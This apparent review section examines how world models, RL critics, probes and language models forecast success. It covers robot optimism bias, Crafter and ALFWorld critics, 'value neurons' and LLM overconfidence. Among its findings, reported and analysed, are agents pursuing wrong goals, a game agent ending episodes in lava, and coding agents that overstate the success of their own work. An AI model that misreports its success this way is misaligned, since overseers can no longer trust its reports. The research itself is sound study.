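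Xu and colleagues tested whether ordinary failures, which would be easier to collect, work as well as failures from altered actions. They ran the policy 8,000 times, found 238 failures, and used 140 of them to replace 140 failures from altered actions. The two training sets were otherwise the same.

| Data added to the original training set | Failing sequences valued above 0.5 | Average value, failing | Average value, successful | Gap |
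|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| 140 of the policy's own failures, plus successes | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| 140 failures from altered actions, plus successes | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The policy's own failures lowered the values of failing and successful sequences by similar amounts, while the altered actions lowered mainly the values of failing ones. One possible reason is that an altered run is identical to a successful run up to the point of change, so only the actions from that point on can explain the difference in outcome. None of the policy's own failures matched a successful run this closely. Even when the policy had also succeeded from the same starting position, the actions in the two runs differed from the first step onward.

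The comparison favours the altered actions in one respect, because the test cases contain the same six kinds of alteration. Xu and colleagues also note that the failures differ in type and timing, so the shared beginning may not be the whole explanation.

What a model learns about one untaken action may not carry over to another. Repair worked well for weak grips, early releases and tilted wrists, but did not help with shaking on contact. When the researchers left tilted wrists out of the added data, optimistic values rose from 58% to 70% in one group of tilted-wrist failures. Repair on one set of LIBERO tasks helped somewhat on two other sets and hardly at all on a third.

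A physical robot arm that picks up a cup gave similar results. Here the model predicts video, and Xu and colleagues count a prediction as optimistic if its final image is closer to a recorded success than to a recorded failure. Predictions were optimistic for 27 of 30 failing sequences after training on successes alone, and for 10 of 30 after repair. People who watched half of these predictions without knowing which model had made them reported fewer successes than the automatic measure gave, but they also found the repaired model less optimistic. They judged that none of its 15 predictions showed success, compared with 8 of 15 for a model that had only adapted to the scene.

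Better predictions didn't make the robots more capable. In simulated kitchen tasks, one repaired model distinguished altered actions from the originals about four times as strongly as before, but it opened a drawer in only 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28. Longer training reversed most of that loss.

### Lower optimism is not enough

A model that predicts failure for everything has no optimism bias, but it is useless. On LIBERO-10, the third set of LIBERO tasks, the model comes close to doing this. It gave only 2.5% of failing sequences a value above 0.5, which looks excellent compared with 80% elsewhere. But it also gave 99% of successful sequences a value of 0.5 or less, and it could tell the two apart no better than chance, both before and after repair.

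Discounting probably explains the low values. The model's training target is a final reward of 1, multiplied by 0.99 for each remaining step. A success that is certain but 69 steps away is therefore worth 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.4998, just under the threshold. The LIBERO-10 tasks are long, so a low value there may only mean that many steps remain.

Wrong labels can also make a model seem less optimistic than it is. Xu and colleagues trained one model with every altered run marked as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. It gave optimistic values to 10% of the failures in its training data, compared with 17% for the properly trained model. But it gave successful actions an average value of only 0.147, and the gap between its values for success and failure on the training cases was 0.062. On new failures, the share with optimistic values was back up to 58%.

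Any test for optimism about untaken actions therefore needs successful actions as well as failing ones. The repaired model does much better on this comparison, though part of its fall in optimism came from a general fall in values. It gave a value of 0.5 or less to 38% of the successful altered runs, up from 31% before repair, and for tilted wrists the share rose from 35% to 68%.

### Accurate about the policy, wrong about the rest

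A model can make these errors and still forecast its own policy well. If e(s, a) is the error of its prediction for action a, the error of its on-policy forecast for the next step is the average over the actions that the policy takes:

error on policy = Σₐ π(a|s) e(s, a)

Suppose the lamp robot presses at 99% of its chances, and its model predicts light with probability 0.9 whatever it does. The true on-policy probability is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, so the forecast is too high by 0.009. The prediction for waiting is too high by 0.9, a hundred times as much. Comparing the forecast with what happens would hardly reveal this error, and the more reliably the robot presses, the harder the error would be to detect.

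Similarly, Cosmos Policy failed in only 238 of 8,000 runs, so a forecaster that always predicted success would be correct in about 97% of them.

Before its final stage of training, the robot world model in *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) predicted the video that followed recorded actions more accurately than four rival models did. The researchers then changed where the robot's hand ended up in 160 test cases. The predicted arm still moved as commanded, but in 48% of the videos annotators saw something wrong with how it interacted with objects. In a typical error, an object rises with the gripper even though the gripper missed it. One rival model was less accurate on the recorded actions but made interaction errors in only 7.5% of cases.

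Li and colleagues had no recordings of what the altered actions would really do, so they trained a separate network on people's judgements of faulty videos and used it to penalise visible faults. This brought the rate down to 6.25%. The method removes impossible events, but a physically possible video can still show the wrong outcome.

Such errors also affect tests that use a world model to estimate how often a robot's policy succeeds. *WorldGym* (2025) added random noise to a policy's actions, and its world model overestimated the policy's success by a wide margin, although it still ranked the less noisy versions higher. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports that two world models overestimated success rates most for the weakest policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike than they were.

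But the errors aren't always optimistic. A world model that *PrimeSim* (2026) used for comparison underestimated the success rates of the three strongest of eight policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. Their actual rates in the simulator were 79%, 82% and 85%.

Both errors would follow if a model's predictions depended too little on the actions. At the extreme, a model that predicted 60% success for every policy would be 30 points too high for a policy that succeeds 30% of the time and 25 points too low for one that succeeds 85% of the time. When most attempts in the training data succeed, the mistakes look like optimism. On this account, a model trained mainly on failed attempts should be too pessimistic about good actions. In both cases the model would be predicting what usually happened in training, which doesn't require a preference for good outcomes.

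World models also tend to understate the effects of changes to a scene. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models on pairs of similar scenes in which a small change, such as moving a basket, made a robot's policy succeed much less often. On one set of two-armed tasks, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the effect of the change. Accurate overall success rates can also hide errors about how a policy fails. The model that tracked success rates best was still poor at predicting the stage of the task at which each policy went wrong.

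Varied experience seems to help here too. The world model in *PlayWorld* (2026) learned from a robot that played with objects by itself, instead of from demonstrations alone. Its predicted success rates for 18 other policies correlated at 0.88 with the rates observed when each policy was tried 20 times on a real robot. This was the strongest correlation of any model compared, even though a single policy generated all of the play.

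## Do trained critics judge well what their own policy avoids?

The robot world models that predicted success for failing actions had learned mostly from successes. A critic that learns alongside its policy trains on more varied behavior, because the policy starts out incompetent and usually keeps some randomness. It might therefore give useful values to things the trained agent seldom does. In late 2026, one group of researchers tested this by editing a critic's input states, and another by trying several actions from the same state.

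### Editing chosen features of a state

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studies a PPO agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The game has 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond, and the agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each one in an episode. Gaining a point of health adds 0.1 to the reward, and losing one subtracts 0.1. After 10 billion steps of training, the researchers froze the networks and recorded 10,000 episodes.

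They then took recorded states and changed a few chosen features (only one in the simplest test), leaving everything else alone. They used the rules of the game to decide which version should have the highest value before comparing the critic's values for the different versions. For example, the agent can mine a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. They took 3,483 moments just before the agent mined its first diamond and made four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. A critic that merely associated diamonds with reward would also give a high value to the version with a diamond but no pickaxe. The researchers left out states in which the agent had the materials to build a new pickaxe.

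| What the researchers changed | Ordering they expected | States | Critic agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, iron pickaxe | Highest value with both | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron, stone pickaxe | Highest value with both | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| Ripeness of a plant | Ripe (edible) above unripe | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Water in view, thirst, health | Water adds most value when the agent is thirsty and weak | 9,473 | 82.3% |
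| Cow in view, hunger, health | A cow adds most value when the agent is hungry and weak | 9,692 | 83.2% |

Values in random order would pass the diamond and iron tests 25% of the time and the plant test 50% of the time, so the critic learned something about what the tools are for. It agreed with the expected orderings more often as the agent became able to reach each achievement during training.

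These are fairly easy cases, though. The diamond, iron and plant states all come from successful runs, one step before the reward. The researchers also set the expected orderings themselves and didn't play on from the edited states to see what the agent would earn. Some edits are not quite neutral either, since the agent can mine the stone that replaced the diamonds, and an unripe plant may still ripen.

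The tests also change states rather than actions, so the critic's values for the edited states are still on-policy forecasts. A spectator model that was also given the rewards could learn the same orderings, so these orderings don't show that the agent wants diamonds.

### A full inventory as a sign of progress

The critic's forecasts start high and fall to nearly zero as an episode goes on. This makes sense, because each achievement gives reward only once. But the agent has no memory, so the critic must estimate the remaining reward from the current observation alone. Naderi and colleagues suspected that it relies on the inventory, which fills with tools and materials as the agent progresses.

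To check, the researchers took one observation from 20% of the way through each episode and one from 80%, and swapped their inventories. The late inventory lowered the forecast for both observations in 89.1% of episodes. They conclude that the critic has learned that the game's rewards are finite.

The swap also exposes a mistake in the critic's ordering. A full inventory usually means that the agent has already collected most of its rewards, so a low forecast is reasonable in ordinary play. But if someone hands a beginner a pickaxe, the reward for making one is still available, and the beginner can start mining sooner. Likewise, emptying an experienced player's inventory doesn't bring back rewards the player has already received. The critic's ordering is therefore wrong about the effect of changing the inventory, but the researchers counted it as a success.

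The same shortcut causes an error with stone, which can only be mined with a wood pickaxe. Because stone is common, being able to mine it adds little value, and the critic usually gives a lower value to stone with the pickaxe than to stone without it. The agent makes a wood pickaxe in practically every episode, yet someone inferring its preferences from this critic might conclude that it dislikes owning tools.

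### Forecasts at the edge of the lava

In 69.0% of the recorded episodes, the agent ended the episode by walking into lava. The reward rules don't penalize this, but they deduct 0.1 for each point of health the agent loses while dying of hunger or thirst. In the states just before the agent entered the lava, its food, water or energy had dropped to 2 or below in 99.2% of cases, and its health was still full in 57.2%.

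Once the agent has most of its achievements, staying alive offers little. Suppose it loses a point of health now and regains it ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two rewards add up to:

−0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ −0.01

Ending the episode is worth 0, which is slightly better. This difference in value explains the behaviour without reference to mood, although Naderi and colleagues call states with negative forecasts "depressed".

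The critic's forecast was negative in 71.8% of the states just before the agent entered the lava. But if the agent were certain to take that step, an accurate forecast would be exactly 0, because no rewards would follow. A negative forecast is accurate only if the agent might do something else. For example, if it enters the lava with probability 0.9 and staying out is worth −0.3, the forecast should be 0.1 × (−0.3) = −0.03, and anything lower would be too pessimistic. The 71.8% also needs to be compared with the rate at similar moments when the agent stayed out of the lava, since the forecasts are close to zero for most of the late game.

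A controllability test would miss this behaviour altogether, because here a skilled agent with full control over the outcome has unfavourable forecasts.

The researchers trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for dying. It stopped walking into lava, and it mined diamonds and ate plants more often. This shows that the reward rules had produced the first agent's habit of walking into lava, but not whether that agent would have changed its behaviour if lava had stopped ending the episode.

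### Trying four actions in a household game

Deriving action values from state values requires knowing where each action leads. With no reward along the way and no discounting, an action's value is the average value of the state that follows it.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this relation in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The only reward is 1 for finishing within 40 actions, so the value of a state is the probability of success from there. The agent was a language model with about 4 billion parameters, partway through training with PPO.

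At every step, the policy proposed four actions. The researchers carried out each distinct proposal in a copy of the game, and the critic gave a value to each resulting state. The agent then took the action with the highest value in the real game. In another version, a world model predicted the results, so nobody had to try the actions first. Each method played the same 274 games:

| How the agent chose | Games won |
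|---|---|
| First proposal | 54.4% |
| Most common proposal | 56.9% |
| Any proposal that finishes the task at once, otherwise the most common | 59.5% |
| Highest critic value, results predicted by an untrained language model | 61.7% |
| Highest critic value, results predicted by a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Highest critic value, real results | 70.4% |

Most of the improvement from 56.9% to 70.4% came from choices made before the final step, because spotting a winning move accounts for less than three points. The critic therefore had some usable information about actions the policy would often not have chosen.

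But the 70.4% overstates how much the critic knew that the policy didn't. Carrying out an action can reveal what is inside a cabinet, which the policy could not see when it proposed actions. When the researchers removed newly revealed objects from the real results, the agent won only 59.1% of games.

The predicted results make a fairer comparison because they don't reveal the real outcomes in advance, but part of the gain comes from the world model, which had learned where objects tend to be. It exactly predicted only 26% of the observations that revealed new objects, but it was fairly good at estimating whether the object the agent needed would be among them. It had also learned from 48,000 recorded steps, and 44% of them showed the results of proposals that the policy had not chosen. The robot world models lacked this kind of evidence.

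All four proposals came from the policy, so the experiment doesn't test the critic on actions that the policy never proposes.

### Where the choices are close

Gao and colleagues also tested the critic's rankings directly. At randomly chosen states, they carried out each proposal and let the policy finish the game three times. This gave 195 pairs of actions with different success rates. The critic ranked only 57% of these pairs correctly, and the median difference between the values it gave the two actions was 0.008.

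The critic ranked pairs more accurately when the difference was larger. It ranked 53% correctly in the half with the smaller differences, which is indistinguishable from chance with about 100 pairs, and 71% in the quarter with the largest differences. In 12 pairs, one action led to success all three times and the other never did. The critic ranked 11 of these correctly.

Changing a single action should usually make only a small difference, since an agent that opens the wrong cabinet can usually open another. A critic with such a poor record could still raise success by 13.5 points because most of the many choices in a game hardly matter, and the critic does best on the few that matter a lot.

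The 57% figure probably also makes the critic look worse than it is, because three attempts per action give a noisy measure of success. Suppose one action truly succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. Leaving out ties, three attempts at each would put them in the right order only about 63% of the time, so even a perfect critic would appear to get more than a third of such pairs wrong.

A critic can still look inaccurate when the true values are measured better. *VinePPO* (2024) tested a PPO critic on maths problems, using 256 attempts per state to estimate the true values. For most of training, the critic was near chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Yet PPO's critics in these experiments explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, which is normally a sign of a good critic.

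A critic can predict success rates accurately overall and still be unable to rank the possible next steps, because most of the variance lies between problems. Suppose half the problems have a success rate of about 0.9 and the other half about 0.1, and the choice of next step raises or lowers this by 0.02. A critic that outputs 0.9 or 0.1 and ignores the step explains 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.02²) = 99.75% of the variance in success rates. It can't rank the steps, and checking only its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this.

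Large differences are not always reliable either. Gao and colleagues tested three fully trained critics in ScienceWorld, a harder text game in which the agent carries out simple science experiments. The critics ranked 47% to 54% of all pairs correctly, and 48% to 54% of the fifth of pairs with the largest differences. The samples were small, with only five attempts per action, but they don't support a general rule that one can trust a critic when its values are far apart.

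### What the policy leaves unused

In Gao and colleagues' agent, the policy and the critic are separate add-ons to the same frozen language model, and the policy never receives the critic's output during play.

The researchers tested whether the policy could have used the critic's information. At 8,042 decision points, they recorded which proposal the critic preferred, using the world model's predictions. They then trained the policy towards those proposals, without any reward from the game. Playing alone, the policy went from winning 57.1% of games to 65.3%. When they instead trained it towards its own most common proposals, it won 56.9%. So the policy could learn information from the critic's comparisons that ordinary training had not yet taught it.

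The gap narrowed with more training but didn't close. After 55 rounds, an ordinary PPO policy won 89.8% of games by itself, 92.5% when the critic chose among predicted results, and 94.0% when the critic chose among actual results.

The mismatch between policy and critic is even plainer in ScienceWorld. The game rejects commands it can't interpret, which wastes a step. Of three policies compared, the one that wasted the fewest commands had the critic that was worst at telling rejected commands from accepted ones. Given pairs with one of each, the ordinary PPO critic rated the accepted command's result higher 65% of the time, and the critic from a PPO variant that starts several attempts from the same point did so 80% of the time. Late in training, on tasks with several stages, the game still rejected 37.5% of the ordinary PPO policy's commands and 40.2% of the variant's. Gao and colleagues'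 own method, which trains the policy on the critic's comparisons throughout, reduced this to 29.5%, but its final critic rated the accepted command higher only 60% of the time.

The likely reason is that the critic's judgment of a command has little effect on how the policy is updated. PPO updates the policy using each action's advantage, which also includes changes in value at later steps. From one step to the next, the ordinary critic's value fell by 0.003 on average after a rejected command and rose by 0.002 after an accepted one. Later events easily outweigh such small changes, so 39% of rejected commands had a positive advantage, which encourages the policy to repeat them.

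In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) report a related gap within language models, whose internal states can favour a better action than the one the models choose.

### Which network makes the choice

In CoinRun, the critic's values peaked at the wall, but the policy ran through it. Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy could pursue the wrong thing even if its critic had learned the true value function, so a bad critic isn't needed to explain this kind of mismatch. The wasted commands in ScienceWorld are a milder example, where the critic is often right but the policy acts against its estimates.

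*[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*, a forum post from January 2026, takes the opposite view. It argues that model-based reinforcement learning has "a clear critic component which determines the goals of the AI". That fits an agent that chooses its actions by scoring their predicted results, but not a trained PPO agent whose policy never uses the critic.

Gao and colleagues' experiment turns one kind of agent into the other by letting the critic choose among the policy's proposals. The policy and the critic stay the same, but the critic's ranking now affects what happens. The critic values the same states most in both agents, so to work out what either agent pursues, we also need to know how it uses the critic.

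Even when the critic chooses, the policy limits the options. The outcome with the highest value may never happen because the policy proposes no action that leads there. But removing that limit and searching for whatever a model rates most highly is a poor way to discover an agent's goal, because the search tends to find the model's largest mistakes. *CriticJEPA* (2026) tested a world model's predictions of how close different actions would bring a simulated robot to its target. The model's ranking of ordinary candidates had a correlation of 0.41 with the real results. For actions found by searching for the best predictions, the correlation was −0.03, and the average optimism of the predictions rose from 1.9 to 17.4.

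## What do language models' forecasts of their own success show?

A PPO agent's forecasts come from its critic, a network trained to produce them. A language model in everyday use normally has no critic, but researchers can get a forecast of whether it will succeed in two other ways. They can train a small network to read a forecast from the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text, or they can ask the model to give its chance of success as a number. The two forecasts often disagree, and they are evidence of different things.

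### Reading a forecast before the answer begins

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for something like a value function inside language models. Their target was the model's own chance of answering correctly, the same on-policy forecast that critics for maths problems make.

The researchers used a probe instead of a critic. The probe is a small separate network that takes the activations of one layer as input, and they trained it on the model's recorded answers by temporal-difference learning. They then took its output at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

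A layer's activations form a long list of numbers, and Xu and colleagues call each position in the list a neuron. They removed the probe's inputs one group at a time, starting with those it weighted least. The forecasts stayed about as good with fewer than 1% of the inputs left. They call the remaining neurons "value neurons", by analogy with brain cells that respond to expected reward.

The forecasts were only moderately good. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The probes averaged 0.67 across two sets of questions and four small models from 2024 to 2026. The same models' stated confidence scored 0.52, and question length alone scored 0.62. The comparison slightly favors the probes because the researchers used whichever number of neurons worked best.

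A probe like this can't show whether a model is optimistic. Training fits the probe's output to real results, so it learns to correct any bias in what it reads. If a number inside the model were 0.9 for questions that the model gets right 60% of the time, the probe would learn to turn 0.9 into 0.6. The AUC wouldn't reveal the bias either, since it depends only on how the forecasts rank.

### Removing the value neurons

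To test whether a model needs its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them in one layer to zero. The model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B (2024) with extra reinforcement learning on maths. It normally solved 75.2% of the problems in MATH500, a standard maths test. As controls, they zeroed equal numbers of neurons chosen at random, neurons that a next-token prediction probe relied on, and neurons selected by Wanda, a method for finding the important parts of a network.

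| Layer | Without value neurons | Without random neurons | Without next-token neurons | Without Wanda's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

Removing the value neurons in layer 2 also lowered accuracy by 40 points on an easier maths test and by 16 points on science questions, but changed it by less than 4 points on two tests of factual recall. The researchers take this as a sign that the neurons may be related specifically to reward.

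Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary. A probe trained on a different batch of answers might pick out different neurons. Some of the selected neurons may also have unusually large activations, and zeroing such neurons could do a lot of damage whatever they represent. Removing several known kinds of outlier from layer 2 lowered accuracy on MATH500 by at most 9.4 points, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. They credit an independent, pre-registered replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the results.

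Even without these problems, it would be unclear what the neurons do. A probe that predicts whether the lamp robot will succeed might rely on the robot's battery voltage, because a robot with a flat battery fails. Setting the voltage to zero would stop the robot, whereas zeroing a random reading probably wouldn't, even though the voltage isn't a forecast. Similarly, the value neurons may carry information about the problem that the model needs in order to solve it and that also predicts success.

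The contrast with factual recall might arise because solving a maths problem takes many steps, whereas recalling a fact takes few. If the damage made each step go wrong an extra 1% of the time, a one-step answer would lose about 1 percentage point of accuracy, but only about half of 70-step answers would be free of new errors (0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49).

Swapping one option's forecast with another's, as with the lamp robot's two switches, would better test whether the model uses its forecasts to choose. Xu and colleagues leave targeted steering of these neurons for future work.

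They found that value neurons probably exist before reinforcement learning. They trained separate probes on the original Qwen2.5-7B and on two versions with reinforcement learning, then compared the top 1% of neurons from each. When the original's top neurons were combined with those of each version in turn, 28% of the combined set appeared in both models for one version and 29% for the other, where chance would give 0.5%. So these neurons are unlikely to be a desire for reward that reinforcement learning put there. A network that only predicts text can already use information about how well a solution is going, because good and bad solutions continue differently.

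### Hard for people and hard for the model

A probe might predict a model's success merely by recognising hard questions. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, using American school maths competition problems with difficulty scores based on students' results. They trained one set of probes to predict those scores and another to predict how often the model succeeded over repeated attempts.

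The probes' rankings correlated at 0.83 to 0.87 with the students' difficulty scores, but only at 0.40 to 0.64 with the models' own success rates. A simple method that used only the words of the question reached 0.72 to 0.74 for the students' scores and 0.25 to 0.47 for the models' success rates. The activations therefore contain some information about the model's own chances that the wording doesn't reveal, although student difficulty is much easier to read from them. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, the probe also predicted the model's failures better than the students' scores did.

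The forecasts got worse when the model reasoned for longer. The next table averages three sets of maths problems and counts the most common of five answers as the model's answer:

| Reasoning setting of GPT-OSS-20B | Correct | AUC, linear probe | AUC, non-linear probe | AUC, words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

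At the high setting, a non-linear probe recovered most of what the linear probe had lost. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the information is still there but harder to read. That can't be the whole explanation, because non-linear probes did even worse than linear ones at predicting the success rate itself. Longer reasoning may also mean that more of what decides the outcome happens after the probe's measurement.

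The model wrote more on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. Long reasoning is therefore often not a sign of self-doubt.

The researchers also used the probes to choose which of several models should answer each question. On one set of maths problems, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at about 70% lower cost. A separate program used the forecasts to make these choices, so the choices are no evidence of what any of the models wants.

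### Asking the model

Language models' stated forecasts can be biased because they have not been corrected against results, and most are too high. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models from 2024 and 2025 whether they could solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them try. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, though most gave higher forecasts to the tasks they could solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

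In another experiment, the researchers asked for a new forecast after every step of a longer software task. As the work went on, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from late 2025 on 100 difficult software tasks. One copy of each model did the work and another estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, the estimating copy could read the code but not run it. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code), either normally or with instructions to look for bugs.

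| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The paper's headline figure is that some agents predict 77% success but achieve 22%. The 77% is Gemini's estimate after reviewing finished work, and Gemini's forecasts before the attempt were even further off.

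Looking for bugs lowered GPT's estimates by about as much for good patches as for bad ones, so it made the model less confident but no better at telling them apart. The other two models' estimates fell more for bad patches, though with 100 tasks this difference could be due to chance.

Models sometimes underestimate their chances too. Three quarters of the way through its tasks, Claude's average forecast had fallen to 17%, which was 10 points too low. It fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed.

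All these tasks depend on what the agent does, so a high forecast could in principle reflect real control, but comparing forecasts with results shows that much of it is bias. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) gives a clear example of how one can replace the other. In the study, three models forecast their success at jobs that involve typing commands into a computer terminal. One of them, Tmax-9B, is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on such jobs.

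| Model | Actual success | Overestimate | Implied average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 80% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 77% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 86% |

With Qwen3.5-9B as the reference policy, the extra training raised control by 13 points and reduced bias by 16. The forecast fell by only 3 points, so a tester who looked only at the forecast would have thought the training had changed very little. On a harder set of jobs, the three models overestimated their success by 41, 24 and 15 points.

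*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how well language models assess themselves, lists several suggested causes of overconfidence, including training on human preferences, long tasks, and datasets in which failure and uncertainty rarely occur. The last resembles the problem with robot world models that learn mostly from successful demonstrations. None of these explanations requires the model to want anything.

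### Decisions that fit the forecasts

Barkan and colleagues also tested what models do with their forecasts. They offered each model a series of nine contracts, each for a programming task that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. The model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would have earned nothing on average, while a model with perfect foresight would have averaged 50 cents per contract offered. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined.

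The decisions came close to following a simple rule, which was to accept whenever the stated chance exceeded some threshold. The researchers used the thresholds to work out how much each model valued money, as economists do with people. Let u(w) be the value of having w dollars. A model whose stated chance p is exactly at its threshold should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w)

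Suppose a model with no money yet accepts a contract only if it puts its chance of success at 0.7 or higher. If its utility function u has u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) = −0.7/0.3 ≈ −2.3, so losing a dollar matters more than twice as much to it as gaining one. All the models were cautious in this sense, but they still chose badly because they overestimated their chances of success. A model that puts its chance at 0.8 when it is really 0.5 expects to earn 60 cents per contract but earns nothing on average.

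Some models learned from their losses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose, although its stated forecasts had fallen much less than its acceptance rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions and earned roughly nothing.

Claude changed its actions when its usual ones stopped making money, like a robot that pulls a cord when the switch stops working. This is better evidence of a goal than any of the forecasts. But the models were told to maximise profit, and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence and a reason to be more selective, so Claude may simply have followed that advice.

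The fit between forecasts and decisions is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each model wrote its forecast and then its decision on the same line. A text predictor would tend to write "yes" after a high number and "no" after a low one, whether or not it cared about money. To check, an experimenter could replace the number before the model writes its decision and see whether the decision changes. An experimenter could also pay $1 for every wrong solution. The model should then submit bad code if it wants profit, but not if it wants to solve the task.

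### Forecasts about other people's lives

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models from 2024 to early 2026 about outcomes they can't affect, such as whether a student will pass an exam. The instructions describe the model as an outside observer. Control over the outcomes therefore can't explain a tilt in the answers.

The 60 scenarios have no known true probabilities, so the researchers compared each model's answers with each other. In separate queries, they asked for the probability of the good outcome, s⁺, and of the bad outcome, s⁻, both on a scale from 0 to 100:

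Skew = s⁺ − (100 − s⁻)

If a model gives the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, the skew is 72 − (100 − 20) = −8. Consistent answers add up to 100%, so their skew is zero.

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive average skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Of the 16 models, 14 were optimistic, with averages from +4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Two were pessimistic, Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. When a scenario stated the probability, every model repeated it correctly. Describing the person in the scenario as "you" changed the skew by less than 2 points in the two models tested.

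Skew measures whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate. It is also a poor measure of optimism. The formula is equivalent to s⁺ + s⁻ − 100, which treats good and bad outcomes in exactly the same way. The weather example, where the true chance of a dry day is 30%, shows what follows from this:

| Forecaster | Chance of dry | Chance of wet | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
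| Accurate | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Too hopeful, but consistent | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Overrates whichever outcome the question names | 40 | 80 | +20 |
| Overrates dry weather and underrates wet | 45 | 40 | −15 |

The last forecaster is the most clearly optimistic of the four, yet it would count as a pessimist.

Averages for six of the models suggest that this matters in practice. Claude Haiku 4.5, which counts as optimistic, gave the good outcomes an average probability of 49.8% and the bad ones 56.4%. GPT-5.4-mini's averages were both above 55%, which Cho and Koshiyama describe as joint inflation rather than directional optimism. Positive skew looks more like a tendency to overestimate the probability of whatever the question asks about than like optimism.

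The researchers compared 11 models before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training lowered the skew in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points. Post-training is the likely cause of these changes because both models in a pair share the same earlier training, although two of the Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time before post-training. A company's choice of training method can therefore change how its model answers questions about probability. Testing whether it also makes the model more hopeful would require comparing the model's answers with outcomes that have happened.

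### Forecasts for oneself and for another model

A model that overestimates its own success may be underestimating how hard the tasks are. Asking it to forecast another model's success on the same tasks can help show whether the error is specific to itself. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) approximates this by having a model answer as people with different levels of expertise, and comparing its overconfidence in those roles with its overconfidence when it answers as itself. But the same network is answering in every role, with different instructions.

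Kaddour and colleagues made a small comparison between real models. GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro each reviewed finished patches by both models, on 25 tasks:

| | GPT's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT's average estimate | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini's average estimate | 91% | 72% |
| Actual success on all 100 tasks | 35% | 22% |

Taken alone, GPT appears to favour its own work by 23 points. But Gemini also preferred GPT's patches, by 19 points, and those patches did succeed more often. If f_AB stands for model A's estimate of model B's success, the average preference for one's own work is:

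½[(f_AA − f_AB) + (f_BB − f_BA)]

The models' true success rates cancel out of this formula, so a difference in skill can't affect the result. Here it gives ½(23 − 19) = 2 points, which is negligible with 25 tasks. Both models greatly overrated both sets of patches, so their overconfidence doesn't seem to be mainly about themselves.

In a fuller experiment, two models would each forecast both models' results on several hundred tasks before either attempted them. Both would get the same wording and the same information about how each had done on earlier tasks. Each model would then try every task about 20 times to establish its true success rate. In some trials, the experimenters would describe the forecasting model's own record under another name. If its forecasts are lower in those trials, the label "you" is adding confidence that the record doesn't justify.

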